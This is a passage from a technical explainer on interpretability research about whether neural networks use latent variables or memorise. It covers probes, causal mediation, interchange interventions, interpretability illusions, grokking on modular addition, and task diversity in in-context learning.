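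The failures arose during the continuations. Training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, but the rides used to reconstruct the map began a median of 32 moves away. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the two initial routes the same and moved the destination farther away, the same-state score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The activations still identified the correct intersection after both routes in 99.8% of cases. The score was meant to measure whether the model recognised a shared state, but it depended heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride was.

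This reply doesn't work for the models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the random-walk model, but only 12.7% and 17.1% in the two shortest-route models. This internal evidence is consistent with those two models' low behavioural scores.

### Extrapolating from a few examples

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a trained model learns something new. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some generalisations over others when the examples don't determine the answer for other inputs. A model that has learned the state of a world should favour generalisations that depend only on that state. Vafa and colleagues call the test an inductive bias probe, but unlike the probes in earlier sections, it uses only the model's outputs.

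In one test on Othello, each board position was given a random label of 0 or 1, and a model was then trained on 100 labelled examples. This was repeated with 100 sets of labels. If the model uses the board, it should predict the same label for two move sequences that lead to the same position, and often predict different labels for sequences that lead to different positions. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 for the first property and 0.624 for the second. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.708 and 0.843.

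Previous training thus did not help on this test, but it helped a great deal with ordinary questions about the board. The trained transformer learned to identify which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one, so it had evidently learned something reusable about the board. The models also tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which suggests they had learned a coarser variable than the full position.

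In the paper's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. When the researchers trained the transformer further to predict this force on each planet, its predictions were poor.

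To see what rule the model was following, they used a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of predictions. It found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. As a check, they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. This method predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible for a system that used the right variables.

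Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's positions and ten known force values, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognise this as well as calculate the missing values.

### A different latent variable

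In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the orbit model's failure to the way it received coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, initially random, so the model had to learn which bins were close together. A linear probe of the trained model recovered the coordinates only roughly, explaining about 86% of their variation. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate distances or forces reliably.

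Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on a simpler set of orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the inputs to make long predictions stable. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, probes explained 99.8% of the variation in the shape of the orbit's ellipse but only about 90% of the variation in the force. With two positions, they explained 99.9% for the force and about 90% for the ellipse. The networks with longer histories made more accurate predictions.

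A network that extrapolates badly when predicting forces may still have a compact latent variable, the ellipse that Kepler used before Newton explained it. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that an experimenter has to specify in advance which world model to test for. Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from probes, which can't show that the networks used the quantities the probes detected. The evidence also comes from new networks, so it doesn't establish that the original orbit model was fitting ellipses.

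### What a complete table would do

A lookup table that covers the whole tested range passes all of these tests. It can have rows for each jammed door, give matching continuations after equivalent routes, and store the right extrapolation for every set of examples an experimenter might supply. The tests are therefore informative only when the system is too small to hold such a table and the inputs are new.

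The taxi models meet the first condition. Intersections in the Manhattan map have an average of 2.15 streets leading out, so there are roughly $10^{33}$ routes of 99 moves from any starting point. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and could store only about 5.4 billion bits at the rate that Morris and colleagues measured. If it handles new routes correctly, it can't be looking up the whole route. It could still be using a patchwork of rules that happens to work on the routes in the test, so rare situations, such as long rides with many detours, are more revealing than typical ones.

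A system that tracked the taxi's position could use a much smaller table. There are about 21 million combinations of current intersection and destination, and a table with one row for each could supply every turn. The system would choose every turn by lookup, but the taxi's position would still be a real mediator, because all routes to the same intersection would lead to the same row for a given destination.

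## Tests that change the inside of a network

A behavioural test changes a system's inputs and records its outputs. With a neural network, an experimenter can also overwrite an internal value during a calculation and check whether the output changes as predicted. This can distinguish a network that adds by carrying the one from a network that has memorised sums, even when both answer every question correctly. But such tests can identify intermediate values that the network doesn't use, and miss ones that it does.

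### Why a successful probe is not enough

Researchers often start with a probe. Suppose a network adds numbers from 0 to 99, and a probe on its activations predicts with 98% accuracy whether the units digits produce a carry. The probe could reach this accuracy even if the network had no carry variable.

The probe may work out the carry itself. There are only 100 pairs of units digits, so if the activations identify the digits, a flexible probe can memorise the 45 pairs that produce a carry. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe to predict random labels. Here they would assign each pair of units digits a fixed random label, 0 or 1. If the probe learns these labels almost as well as the carry, its accuracy on the carry is weak evidence about the network. Jin and Rinard (2024) report in *Latent Causal Probing* that on some tasks probes often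 do about as well on random labels as on real ones.

Control tasks detect memorisation, but a probe can also succeed by doing simple arithmetic. Many researchers use linear probes, which only compare a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. If two activations encode the values of the units digits, a linear probe can add them and check whether the total exceeds 9.5. It would predict the carry perfectly and do badly on the control task's random labels, even though the network had not added the digits.

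Jin and Rinard propose a stricter comparison. They studied a language model trained on short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each training example showed the grid before and after the program ran, but not in between. They trained one probe to read the intermediate grids, and another to read the grids that would result if the program's instructions had different meanings. The alternative grids must be at least as easy for a probe to read as the real ones. If the first probe still does better than the second, the language model's training must have contributed to the result.

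Even when a probe can read a variable from a network's activations, the network may not use that variable. A network that adds numbers could compute the carry but still take its answer from a memorised list of sums. The probe would be equally accurate whether or not the network used the carry, so the experimenter has to change the encoded carry and see whether the answer changes.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

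Causal mediation analysis separates the effect that passes through a proposed mediator from the effect that bypasses it. Let $M(x)$ be the mediator's value on input $x$, and let $Y(x, m)$ be the output on input $x$ when the experimenter forces the mediator to take the value $m$. When the input changes from $x$ to $x'$, the effects are:

$$\text{total effect} = Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x))$$

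$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$$

Measuring all three takes four runs of the network. Suppose the input changes from 47 + 38 to 41 + 32, and the proposed mediator is the carry:

| Input | Carry | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 47 + 38 | 1, its normal value | 85 |
| 41 + 32 | 0, its normal value | 73 |
| 41 + 32 | Forced to 1 | 83 |
| 47 + 38 | Forced to 0 | 75 |

The total effect is 73 − 85 = −12. The direct effect is 83 − 85 = −2, because the last digit falls from 5 to 3 whatever the carry is. The indirect effect is 75 − 85 = −10. Researchers average such effects over many pairs of inputs.

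Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but they don't always. Suppose the network keeps two copies of the carry and adds 1 to the tens digit if either copy is 1. An experimenter who changes one copy from 0 to 1 during 41 + 32 gets 83 instead of 73, the full effect of a carry. But changing one copy from 1 to 0 during 47 + 38 has no effect, because the other copy is still 1. The experimenter should therefore test changes in both directions.

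Jin and Rinard use a version of the indirect effect that measures what happens when the mediator's contribution is missing. In their example, rain makes people bring umbrellas to work, partly because it changes the weather forecast. The effect that passes through the forecast is

$$E[\text{umbrella} \mid \text{rain}] - E[\text{umbrella} \mid \text{rain},\ do(\text{forecast} = \text{sun})],$$

where $do$ means that someone forces the station to forecast sun. Suppose 80% of people bring umbrellas on rainy days, and 50% would do so if the forecast wrongly promised sun. The forecast then accounts for 30 percentage points. If 10% bring umbrellas on sunny days, the direct effect of rain is the other 40 points of the total of 70. This version of the indirect effect always adds up with the direct effect to give the total, but it misses a mediator that has a backup.

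### Swapping the carry

An interchange intervention compares a network with a specific algorithm. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of locating variables in language models, use two-digit addition as one of their tasks. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the proposed algorithm. Here, it adds the units digits, sets the carry to 1 if they total 10 or more, and adds the carry to the tens digits.
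2. Choose the activations that supposedly hold the carry.
3. Run the network on one sum, the source, and record those activations.
4. Run the network on another sum, the base, but replace the same activations with the recorded ones. The rest of the network continues as usual.
5. Make the same swap in the written algorithm and check whether the two answers match.
6. Repeat with many pairs. The share of matching answers is the interchange intervention accuracy.

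With 47 + 38 as the base and 41 + 32 as the source, the algorithm's answer changes from 85 to 75. If the chosen activations hold the carry, the network's answer should change in the same way.

But this pair of sums is not a good test on its own. Because 41 + 32 is 73, moving the tens digit of the answer from one run to the other would also give 75. Even Bob's list of sums could pass if the experimenter swapped the tens digit of its stored answer. Using 21 + 32 = 53 as the source separates the possibilities:

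| What the swap moves into 47 + 38 | Source 41 + 32 | Source 21 + 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | 75 | 75 |
| Tens digit of the answer | 75 | 55 |
| Whole answer | 73 | 53 |
| Nothing the network uses | 85 | 85 |

One of the example pairs in *MIB* has the same weakness. With 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the source, moving the carry, the tens digit or the whole answer gives 82. Mueller and colleagues use such pairs for half of their tests and random pairs for the rest. Random pairs have a different weakness. In about half of them the two sums have the same carry, so a swap that does nothing would match the algorithm on those pairs.

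The experimenter also needs swaps that should not change the answer. Both 16 + 27 = 43 and 47 + 38 = 85 produce a carry, so moving the carry from the first sum to the second should leave the answer at 85. If the activations held the tens digit of the answer instead, the swap would give 45.

The same activations should also work for sums that were not used to find them. Bob's list fails this test because each sum has its own entry.

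Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, found carries that behave this way. They trained 46 small transformers on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Even the five-digit task has 10 billion possible questions, too many for a network with about 10 million parameters to memorise. In the four models they studied most closely, swapping only the carry that determined a digit changed that digit and no others, while control swaps that left the carry the same did not change the digit. Mueller and colleagues looked for a carry in two larger language models and found at best faint signs of one.

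### Variables spread across many activations

A network may store a variable in activations that also encode something else. Suppose it encodes the carry as the difference between two activations, which is 2 for a carry and 0 otherwise, and uses their sum for something else. If the activations are 3 and 1 in the base run and 5 and 5 in the source run, copying both from the source run into the base run would change the sum as well as the carry. The experimenter should copy only the difference and keep the base run's sum of 4, which gives activations of 2 and 2.

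Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such combinations automatically. It rotates the activations into a new set of coordinates, swaps some of these coordinates between runs, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. DAS generally gave the best results of the methods Mueller and colleagues compared. But because it searches for swaps that produce the expected answers, it can find swaps that produce them in the wrong way.

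### Testing the variable against the data

A separate statistical test checks whether a candidate variable $V$ is a natural latent of the data, using both conditions of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. It estimates the information that two observables still share given $V$, $I(X_1;X_2 \mid V)$, and the uncertainty about $V$ given each observable, $H(V \mid X_1)$ and $H(V \mid X_2)$. All three should be close to zero if $V$ is a natural latent.

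Addition shows why the test needs both conditions. As before, $X_1$ is the units digits of the two numbers and their sum, and $X_2$ is all the digits further left. The results, in bits, are:

| Candidate variable | Information still shared | Uncertainty given $X_1$ | Uncertainty given $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of all the units digits | 0 | 0 | 5.65 |
| Units digit of the first number | 0.71 | 0 | 3.04 |
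| A constant | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

Only the carry both accounts for all the information that the units digits share with the other digits and can be predicted from either part. A copy of the units digits accounts for the shared information, but the other digits don't determine it. A constant is easy to predict from either part but accounts for none of the shared information.

With real data, the experimenter has to estimate these quantities from a sample, and chance patterns in the sample look like shared information. With 100,000 random sums, a straightforward estimate would give about 0.07 bits of shared information remaining given the carry, when the true figure is zero. To correct for this, the experimenter can shuffle the values of $X_2$ among sums with the same carry, which removes any real remaining connection, and repeat the estimate. The original estimate is evidence against the mediator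 only if it is higher than the shuffled one.

A network can use a variable that fails this test and may never use one that passes. For example, the counting predictor uses the number of heads in the first twenty flips, which nobody could work out from later flips. An experimenter studying both the world and the network therefore needs both kinds of test.

### Early, necessary, sufficient and specific

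Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, combines several tests into one protocol. The question is whether language models reason mainly in their internal states or in the steps they write out. To count as a mediator, an internal variable must be:

- Early: it predicts the outcome before the model writes the decisive step. A variable that appears later could be a by-product of the answer.
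- Necessary: removing it does more damage than a sham, a comparable edit that doesn't target the variable. This excludes information that the model holds but doesn't use.
- Sufficient: copying its correct value into a run that is going wrong rescues more answers than copying a random value.
- Specific: its effect clearly exceeds that of the strongest sham. This excludes edits that work only by disturbing or stimulating the model in a general way.

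A further test keeps the internal variable and corrupts the written steps, then does the reverse. Wang treats evidence from probes alone as suggestive.

Wang applied the protocol to three language models, using tasks that included arithmetic with carries. On ordinary reasoning tasks built for the study, removing the variable lowered scores by 9.4 points more than a sham intervention did, and restoring it raised them by 7.0 points more than inserting a random value did. Preserving the variable mattered more than preserving the written steps, by 5.6 points, but on tasks that made the written steps part of the solution, the steps mattered more, by 1.4 points.

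These conditions show that a variable contributes to the answer, but a variable could outperform every sham even if most of the calculation bypassed it. The conditions also don't limit the variable's size, so the experimenter still has to rule out trivial mediators such as a copy of the input.

### Mappings that can match anything

DAS can use only rotations to translate between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this limit, a perfect translation exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task, under four further conditions. It must be possible to list the inputs, every layer must keep different inputs distinct, some setting of each layer's activations must produce each possible output, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in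 the right order.

The reason is roughly that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so the translation can identify the entire input from the activations. A swap combines parts of two inputs into a mixture that doesn't occur in normal runs, so the translation can assign to that mixture whichever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer. The translation itself then works as a lookup table, and even a network that had memorised every sum could appear to carry the one.

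Sutter and colleagues showed that a training program can find such translations in practice. In one of their tasks, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible translation, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear translations came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, roughly in line with its progress on the task.

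*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relates this result to older arguments by Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam that, on a loose enough definition of computation, almost any physical system carries out any program. Many philosophers expected causal requirements to solve this problem, but those requirements are not enough without limits on the translation.

There are several remedies:

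- Allowing only linear translations keeps the translation from doing most of the calculation. But it can miss variables that the network encodes in a more complicated way, which is the dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title. They also found that linear translations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even these may learn part of the task.
- Testing on new kinds of input guards against memorised translations. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible translation on sentences with new names, its accuracy was low.
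- Repeating the search on an untrained network guards against translations that could produce the algorithm from anything. A high score there means that a high score on the trained network is uninformative.
- Giving each variable its own block of activations guards against a match that has no definite location. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains, agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

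### Swaps that work through unused pathways

Even a linear edit can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose one neuron is 1 when there is a carry and 0 otherwise, but no later part of the network uses it. Another neuron is 0 on every normal input, but making it negative would lower the tens digit of the answer by 1. The network doesn't normally use either neuron to handle carries.

An experimenter using DAS might swap the sum of the two neurons. The neurons are 1 and 0 in the base run, which has a carry, and 0 and 0 in the source run. The swap lowers the sum from 1 to 0 but leaves the difference unchanged, so the neurons become 0.5 and −0.5. The second neuron is now negative, and the answer changes from 85 to 75, as if the experimenter had found the carry. Swapping each neuron separately reveals the mistake, because neither swap changes the answer.

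Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of illusion in 2023, and Wu and colleagues replied by disputing how common it is. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied it by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts. Liu and Chen switched them off to tell whether a successful swap had depended on them.

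DAS often found the hidden pathways. One task was to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". On this task, for the three kinds of pathway that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, the hidden pathway supplied more than half of the decision in 81–100% of DAS's successes. In GPT-2, the smallest model, that share of successes was at most 7% on a task about singular and plural verbs, where the model's normal signal was stronger. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the genuine location in GPT-2, it still succeeded on 12–26% of the king and queen examples, each time mainly through the hidden pathway.

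One proposed check looks at what happens after the swap. It restricts later neurons to the ranges they have in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 at identifying successes that relied on these three kinds of pathway, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was unreliable for a fourth kind, in which every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

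Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in models without added pathways. With standard methods, no more than 0.8% of successful swaps depended on neurons outside their normal range. This supports the view that such illusions are rare, but only for pathways that rely on out-of-range neurons, because the same check had detected 80–94% of those cases and at most 2.6% of the cases with unusual combinations.

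Another remedy changes the search. Liu and Chen penalised DAS for pushing later activations away from their normal patterns. In GPT-2, this cut the share of king and queen successes that relied on out-of-range pathways from almost all to less than 5%. The penalty failed when DAS couldn't use the genuine location, because most or all of the remaining successes still depended on the hidden pathway.

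### Activations that never occur normally

A swap can produce activations unlike any in a normal run, and the network's response to them may have little to do with how it normally works. Hidden pathways are one consequence of this. Some unusual activations are unavoidable. After the carry from 41 + 32 replaces the carry from 47 + 38, the network holds the units digits 7 and 8 together with a carry of 0. Each value can occur in a normal run, but the combination never occurs in ordinary addition.

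This doesn't matter if later layers read only the carry and the tens digits at that point. An experimenter can also reduce the problem by choosing sources that resemble the base. But similar sums are more likely to give the same answer under different explanations, as 41 + 32 does, so the experimenter also needs some sources that are less similar.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proposes training the swap to keep the new activations close to normal ones in the directions that affect the output. Liu and Chen object that this reduces unusual activations in general without targeting the harmful ones.

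Other researchers try to detect harmful swaps afterwards. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score AI responses, flags activations that are far from their normal distribution and classes them as potentially harmful if the swap also has a large effect on the output. But swapping a genuine mediator should also have a large effect.

Distance from normal activations was also a poor guide in Liu and Chen's experiments. On the king and queen task, the distance to the nearest normal activations scored 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Swaps that worked through a hidden pathway were often closer to normal than genuine ones. The kind of distance that *reward-lens* uses scored from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and pathway.

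### Real mediators that the tests miss

A network can have a real carry that no single swap reveals. If it keeps three copies and uses the majority value, changing any one copy has no effect in either direction, so the experimenter has to change at least two at once. In some networks, later parts also compensate for damage by changing their output when an earlier part stops working.

Quirke and colleagues found redundancy of this kind in a network that could both add and subtract six-digit numbers. They first removed parts one at a time to see which mattered. When they kept only those parts, the network lost much of its accuracy on subtraction. They had missed several parts that handled the "borrow", which is subtraction's equivalent of a carry. Swapping these parts as a group changed the relevant digit every time, while swapping any one of them did almost nothing. Putting back about ten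 missing parts restored subtraction to at least 94% of its original accuracy, while adding ten random parts made little difference.

Swapping parts in groups guards against this error, but there are many possible groups. One of Quirke and colleagues' smaller networks had 152 parts, which form 11,476 pairs and 573,800 groups of three. Very large groups are easier to test but less informative, since swapping an entire layer always works.

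A search for a latent variable can also miss it if researchers look in the wrong place or assume the wrong kind of encoding. Mueller and colleagues found little sign of a carry in some language models, and suggest that these models may not have one or may encode it non-linearly. Their results therefore don't show that these models add by looking up memorised sums.

An experimenter can estimate how often a method misses real structure by trying it on a network whose workings are known. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to use a known procedure for working out who received the mango, then scored several methods on how well they recovered its internal connections. The scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81, and random guessing scored 0.44. The lowest score came from swapping each connection separately. The researchers suggest that this method may have had too few examples, and that testing connections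 one at a time can miss their combined effects. Failing to find a carry is therefore good evidence that a network has none only if the same method finds the carry in a similar network known to have one.

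## Training experiments in which both solutions are possible

Some tasks are small enough for a network to memorise every answer, and regular enough for a short rule to give the same answers. If experimenters know what both solutions look like, they can train a network and see which one it learns. They can then change the data, the length of training, the penalty on large weights or the architecture to see how each affects which solution the network learns.

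### Addition on a circle

The best-studied task of this kind is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the clock has 113 hours, so 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13. A complete table has 12,769 answers, one for each pair of numbers, and takes about 87,000 bits to store. At the rate that Morris and colleagues measured, about 24,000 parameters could hold it.

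Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables like this, with 97 numbers instead of 113, and kept part of each table hidden. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. In one run, on division, they trained the network on half of the table. It learned those answers within 1,000 training steps, but showed very little sign of generalising to the hidden half until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of that half right. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

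The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, when the training data covered 25–30% of the table, cutting that data by 1% lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. On some tables, the networks did not learn a rule. With the formula $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, they only memorised within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

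Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule that a one-layer transformer learned from 30% of the sums on the 113-hour clock. The network had about 227,000 parameters, more than nine times as many as the complete table would need. Its method has four steps:

1. Place each number $a$ on a circle, at the angle $2\pi k a/113$, where $k$ is a fixed whole number.
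2. Combine the sines and cosines of the two angles to get those of their sum, using identities such as $\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$. Going past the top of the circle takes care of the remainder.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113)$, which is 1 for the right answer.
4. Add up the scores from five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For 55 + 71, the right answer, 13, scores 1 on the first circle, while 21 scores 0.998. Adding the scores from all five circles with equal weight gives 13 a total of 5 and 21 a total of 1.40.

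Interventions supported this account. Limiting the neurons' activations to the ten directions that encode the five cosines and five sines halved the loss. Removing those ten directions made the predictions worse than random guessing.

The sum's position on the circle holds 6.8 bits, half as much as the two inputs but exactly as much as the answer, so its small size doesn't distinguish it from a stored answer. The way the network computes it does, because the network uses each number's place on the circle for every sum that contains that number, including sums that weren't in its training data.

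Nanda and colleagues also tracked the rule as it formed. At each stage of training, they measured the loss using only the five key frequencies, and again without them. In the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, the network memorised the training sums. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, it gradually came to use the circle method for those sums. Performance on unseen sums stayed poor until epoch 9,400, then suddenly improved between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the weights storing the memorised answers shrank.

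*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes this as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding, but the two solutions coexisted for thousands of epochs. In a behavioural test at epoch 5,000, the network would have appeared to have only memorised, even though it had already learned part of the circle method.

### Why the rule can be cheaper

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. With weight decay, the training program shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which penalises solutions that need large weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, base their explanation on this penalty. Training minimises

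$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \frac{\alpha}{2} \times (\text{sum of squared weights}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A network gives each possible answer a score. Once it gets all the training answers right, it can still lower its prediction loss by raising the right answers' scores further above the rest, but this usually takes larger weights. If the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both give the right training answers, training favours the more efficient one, which produces higher scores from weights of the same overall size.

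Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each new sum needs its own adjustment, while the circle method handles new sums without any change. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical amount of data above which the circle method becomes more efficient than memorising. The argument resembles the one from description length, with the size of the weights in place of bits.

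To measure separately how large the weights must be for each method, the researchers trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that relied almost entirely on the circle method did not.

They also predicted that a network could lose the rule after learning it. They trained networks on the complete table until every answer was right, then continued training on only a small part of it. With few enough sums, the networks went back to memorising. Accuracy stayed perfect on the sums still in training and fell to nearly zero on the rest. The smaller dataset was still consistent with the rule, but fitting it with the rule took larger weights than memorising it. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the dataset size at which the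 networks went back to memorising.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be evenly matched. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, and at least six generalised only partially. One of their examples settled at 83% accuracy on unseen sums.

They acknowledge that the idea of a single critical size is too simple. Networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70% accuracy on unseen sums with 800–1,000 training sums, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. These figures suggest that the circle method takes about as many resources as memorising 6–16% of the table, depending on where training starts.

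The explanation depends on how efficient each solution is and how quickly it strengthens, and the more efficient solution need not use a latent variable. Varma and colleagues showed this by simulating two fixed lookup tables that were both correct on the training data. On new inputs, one was correct and the other was confidently wrong. When the correct table was twice as efficient but slower to strengthen, the simulation grokked. When it was less efficient than the other table, the simulation never generalised. The explanation matters for latent variables because sharing a variable across many inputs is one way for a real network to be more efficient.

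The explanation is also incomplete, because Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that training without weight decay may still favour efficient solutions, but less strongly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), changing the size of the initial weights can also produce or remove grokking, and grokking occurs on tasks other than arithmetic. Varma and colleagues do not expect such sharp transitions in realistic tasks, where many circuits that differ in efficiency and learning speed each contribute.

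### A list of tasks or a general method

Modular addition uses the same rule for every input, but in-context learning requires a network to work out the rule for each prompt from the examples in that prompt. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses in-context learning to test how the variety of training tasks affects what a transformer learns.

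Each task consists of eight hidden numbers. An example gives eight inputs and a target, which is the sum of each input multiplied by its hidden number, plus some noise. A prompt contains up to 16 examples of one task, and the network predicts each target from its inputs and the examples before it. The inputs and noise are always new, but the tasks come from a fixed set.

Two strategies are possible. The first keeps a list of the training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. If one task's squared errors add up to 1 more than another's, it gets about a seventh of the weight. The second, called ridge regression, calculates the hidden numbers directly. With only one hidden number $w$, the estimate would be

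$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2 + 0.25},$$

where 0.25 is the variance of the noise. The list is the best possible strategy for the training tasks, while ridge regression is the best for new tasks drawn from the full range.

Both strategies use a latent variable, the identity of the task. They differ in whether the network stores a list of the variable's possible values or can compute any value. Feder and Urbanke's two coin networks differ in the same way, since one trained on only two biases and the other on every bias from 0 to 1. Memorising in this experiment therefore means storing a list of tasks, not an answer for each input.

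With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks performed like the list and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks generally made the networks more like the list, whereas above it, more examples made them more like ridge regression, even though the list would have given a lower training loss.

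Lack of storage doesn't obviously explain the threshold. A list of 32,768 tasks contains 262,144 numbers. The network had about 1.6 million parameters, which at Morris and colleagues' rate could store each number with about 20 bits. Raventós and colleagues also considered whether the network might be using a list with imprecise entries. They blurred the entries by whatever amount worked best on new tasks, and the network still did better than the blurred list.

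Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the networks less accurate. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Adding layers to it or widening it raised the threshold, but widening the larger network had no effect. Doubling the number of hidden numbers per task from 8 to 16, and again to 32, roughly doubled the threshold each time. The list entries needed to cover the range of possible tasks grow exponentially with that number, so the general method's advantage increases as tasks become more complicated.

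### When the general solution comes first

Below the threshold, some networks first approached ridge regression and later moved back towards the list. This is the reverse of grokking, and a difference in the training data helps explain it. In modular addition, both solutions fit the training answers perfectly, so the network can eventually settle on the more efficient one. In regression with a fixed set of tasks, the list predicts the training data better, which gives it an advantage that grows with further training.

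Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this trade-off into a formula. They treat a network's prediction as a weighted average of the predictions from a memorising strategy and a general one. The weight on memorising is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, where

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}).$$

$N$ is the amount of training, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and general strategies. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each complexity by compressing the strategy's code and data with several standard programs and taking the smallest result. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the general strategy. Later, the memorising strategy's lower loss can outweigh it.

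The other three symbols, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, are numbers fitted to the networks' predictions in 11 training runs. The formula also predicted the networks' behaviour at amounts of training and numbers of tasks left out of the fit. In regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in predictions. It also worked well for two other tasks, classifying items and estimating the mixture of balls in an urn.

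Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the point at which memorising takes over:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Adding tasks makes the list longer and more like the full range of tasks, which reduces its advantage in fit. Both changes delay the takeover. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple the wait. In the urn task, the wait did grow faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks memorised more readily, which appeared in the formula as a weaker penalty on complexity.

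The formula describes outputs, so its success doesn't show that a network contains two separate predictors. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes instead that there is only one solution, which the network learns in stages. On this view, the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, and networks generalise early because they haven't yet fitted the details. For instance, a network that had learned only the average and spread of the tasks on its list would behave much like ridge regression.

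Researchers also disagree about whether the general solution can last. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drifted towards memorising even with many tasks, which suggests that Raventós and colleagues might have seen the same drift with more training. But Raventós and colleagues had trained their smaller networks for four times as long and found the same threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues accept that a network might never memorise if the two strategies' predictions were similar enough. For a related task with sequences of symbols, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises that a network trained on more than about 7,000 processes would never memorise them.

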